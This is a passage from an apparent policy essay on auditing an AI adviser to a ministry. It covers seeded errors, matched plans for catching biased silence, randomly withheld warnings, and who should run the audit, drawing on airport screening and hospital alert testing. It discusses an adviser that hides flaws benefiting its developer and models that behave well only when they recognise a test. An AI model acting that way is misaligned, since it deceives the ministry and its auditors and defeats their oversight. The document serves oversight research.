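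Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners who find more projected images also find more real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high.

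A screener had to see about 100 images before the score separated strong from weak performers reasonably well (a reliability of 0.7, where 1 is perfect). By the last six months, the screeners found so many of the images that their scores barely differed, and the number needed had risen to 189. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but many stayed in use. A ministry would have to replace its seeded errors much faster, because a developer could train the adviser on any that leaked.

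For a single adviser, the main question is how precisely the auditor can estimate the share of flaws the adviser catches. If the adviser catches 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 71% to 87%.

The estimate is useful only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). About 34% showed a visual glitch, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario. The effect on scores appears to be small. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, the same researchers found that threats lying at an odd angle were easier to spot (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). They estimate that without this glitch the airport's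 miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted flaw in a policy document might be easier to recognise, for example if the auditor's sentence does not match the style of the rest.

### Seeded errors in hospital software

Hospitals use seeded errors to test their warning software. The Leapfrog Group, which rates US hospitals, provides fictitious patients and dangerous prescriptions for them. A clinician enters these into the hospital's system and records which prescriptions set off an alert. According to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020), almost all the scenarios come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The test also includes harmless prescriptions, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts about them, because otherwise software that flagged every prescription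 would get a perfect score.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, so the test seems to measure something that matters to patients.

An adviser that does well in the developer's tests can still do badly in a ministry. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran the Leapfrog medication-safety test on a commercial drug database with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24% to 100%. Each hospital chooses which alerts to display, and some had probably switched off alerts to spare doctors from false alarms. But on average the hospitals failed to flag 19%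 of the prescriptions that could have killed a patient. Auditors should therefore test the adviser with the ministry's own data, instructions and warning threshold.

Seeded errors can also test the minister's staff. The auditor could plant a flaw in an order, suppress the adviser's warning about it and see whether anyone notices. This would measure how much people have come to rely on the adviser's silence. The false missile alert in Hawaii also began as a drill, so someone must be responsible for withdrawing the flawed order before it takes effect.

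### Matched plans

An adviser could catch nearly every seeded error and still raise no objection to plan D. To detect selective silence, auditors can write pairs of plans that contain the same flaw but benefit different parties. In one version, the adviser's developer owns the logistics company that carries the drug. In the other, an unrelated company with the same lorries, prices and safety record carries it. An even-handed adviser should object to both versions equally often.

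The number of plans needed depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. If the adviser warns about a share p₁ of the plans in one group and p₂ in the other, and m is the average of the two, each group needs about

(1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

plans. This gives the test 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, which means that it would overlook a real difference of that size one time in five.

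| Warning rates to tell apart | Plans needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 |

The formula assumes that the two groups contain unrelated plans. If the adviser reviews both versions of each plan, the auditor may need only about 40 pairs to tell 80% from 60%, provided that nearly all the inconsistencies are in the same direction. An AI adviser can review a thousand invented plans quickly. Writing plans that differ enough from one another is harder, and necessary because a thousand copies of one plan with new company names would test only one flaw.

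Some pairs should have nothing wrong with them, so that auditors can check whether the adviser raises more false alarms about rivals. Others should differ only in the draft's stated author, since models tend to judge their own work leniently.

Auditors have to guess whom the adviser might favour, and they will miss any bias they do not think to test for. But if they test 20 possible beneficiaries at the 5% significance level, they should expect about one to appear favoured by chance even if the adviser is fair, so they need to repeat any positive test on new plans.

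### Withholding warnings at random

An adviser could pass all these tests without improving any decisions. The minister might have found the flaws herself, or she might replace a flawed order with a worse one. A before-and-after comparison of the ministry would mix the adviser's effect with everything else that changed. The only reliable way to measure the effect of warnings is to withhold some at random and compare the results, as Wilson's group did with its kidney alerts.

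Suppose that 25% of warnings are correct, that staff fix half of the flaws they are warned about, and that they would find none of these flaws on their own. The minister would then sign a flawed order in 25% of the cases where the auditor withheld the warning and in 12.5% of the cases where the auditor let it through. Each group needs 152 warnings, according to the formula for matched plans. If the adviser objects to 65 of every 1,000 orders, the audit would need nearly 4,700 orders to collect 304 warnings. During the audit, the minister would sign about 19 flawed orders that the withheld warnings would have stopped.

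A ministry might accept this experiment for small grants but not for an epidemic. It could limit the experiment to warnings with an estimated risk just above the threshold, since by its own calculation these are barely worth giving. It could also send the withheld warnings to a safety officer, who would step in before the order takes effect. The ministry would then learn whether staff notice flaws without help, but not what harm the flaws would have done.

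Staff should know that an experiment is under way, because withholding warnings makes silence a less reliable sign that an order is sound. If the auditor withholds half of all warnings, the share of orders without a warning that are flawed rises from 0.4% to about 1.2%. But staff who know about the experiment may check orders more carefully than usual, which would make the adviser look less useful than it is.

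### Warnings that go wrong later

A warning can become useless even if nobody changes the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at Mayo Clinic hospitals between January and June 2023. It excluded the drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings that appear when someone enters a prescription. Many of the most frequent remaining alerts were reminders, for instance to verify a patient's allergies or list of medicines.

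Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode them about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Reviewing a few alerts can therefore address a large share of overrides, and an expert panel reviewed the worst ones in a single session. Removing them is harder, because about half of the interruptions existed to meet regulatory or other compliance requirements.

Three of the 11 alerts had suddenly become more frequent. One appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its frequency rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Mayo had designed the alert for infection-control administrators, but nurses now received it at the worst-affected site, and they thought the matter was outside their job.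 Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it only to the administrators.

A ministry could sort its adviser's warnings by reason and investigate when one kind suddenly becomes more common or staff start overriding it more often. For example, if the health ministry switched from daily to weekly case counts, the adviser might start objecting to every order because the counts were old.

Al Wahsh and colleagues looked only at alerts that staff had overridden, so they could not have found one that had stopped working before January. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions, including missing and false alerts. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis that found signs that malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' checks do not catch them before they reach users. Testing regularly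 with seeded errors would reveal a warning that no longer appears.

### Rare decisions and recognised tests

All these methods work best when there are many decisions to study. An adviser might stay silent on 56 of the 60 major orders a minister signs in a year. If experts find all 56 sound, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of flawed orders among those that drew no warning. Since only 2% of all orders are flawed, this result is compatible with an adviser that never catches anything. Combining several years or ministries would help, but developers may replace the model in the meantime. For a decision to go to war, auditors would have to rely almost entirely on invented cases.

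Experts may also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In the 2022 airport study, screeners agreed closely on whether a projected item seemed to pass through another object (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on whether its shape looked distorted (0.04). Two panels should therefore rate some of the same orders, and auditors should report how well the panels agree on each kind of flaw. The panels will probably agree least about bad strategies, so the audit will be least reliable for some of the most serious mistakes.

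Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An adviser could treat matched plans fairly in a test and still spare plan D in real use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes a tool that imitates an AI company's internal systems and substantially reduces how often models consider that they may be in a test. A ministry could likewise build its test plans from real drafts and submit them through the usual channel. It should be suspicious if the adviser catches far more seeded errors than natural ones. Passing a test that the model may have recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning indicates that it considers the situation simulated.

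### Who should run the audit

A body independent of both the developer and the ministry, such as a national audit office with security clearance, should audit the adviser. The developer could train the model on the test plans or overlook silences that benefit the company. The ministry also has a reason to ignore problems, since a list of overridden warnings could embarrass the minister. The auditor should keep a copy of the log, choose the silent cases for review, write the seeded errors and decide which warnings to withhold. Neither the adviser nor the minister's staff should be able to alter past entries.

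UK airport screening divides the work in a similar way. The technology company QinetiQ writes that it creates and manages the threat items, and reviews the image libraries on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport department. Leapfrog lets hospitals run its test themselves but gives each one a slightly different version to prevent cheating.

An outside auditor also needs the power to demand data. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could not fully evaluate its airport screeners because the test data were incomplete and unreliable. Some airports had not reported results. TSA issued new procedures that October, and by January 2017 it could show GAO monthly reports identifying airports with missing data.

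A complete log would contain plans that ministers considered and never adopted. Officials who fear a leak might write sensitive drafts elsewhere and skip the adviser. The auditor could reduce this risk by limiting access to the drafts and publishing only summary figures, such as the number of reviews, warnings and overrides, and the share of seeded errors caught. The developer needs more detail to fix the adviser, but the auditor should share a test plan that the adviser failed on only after retiring it.
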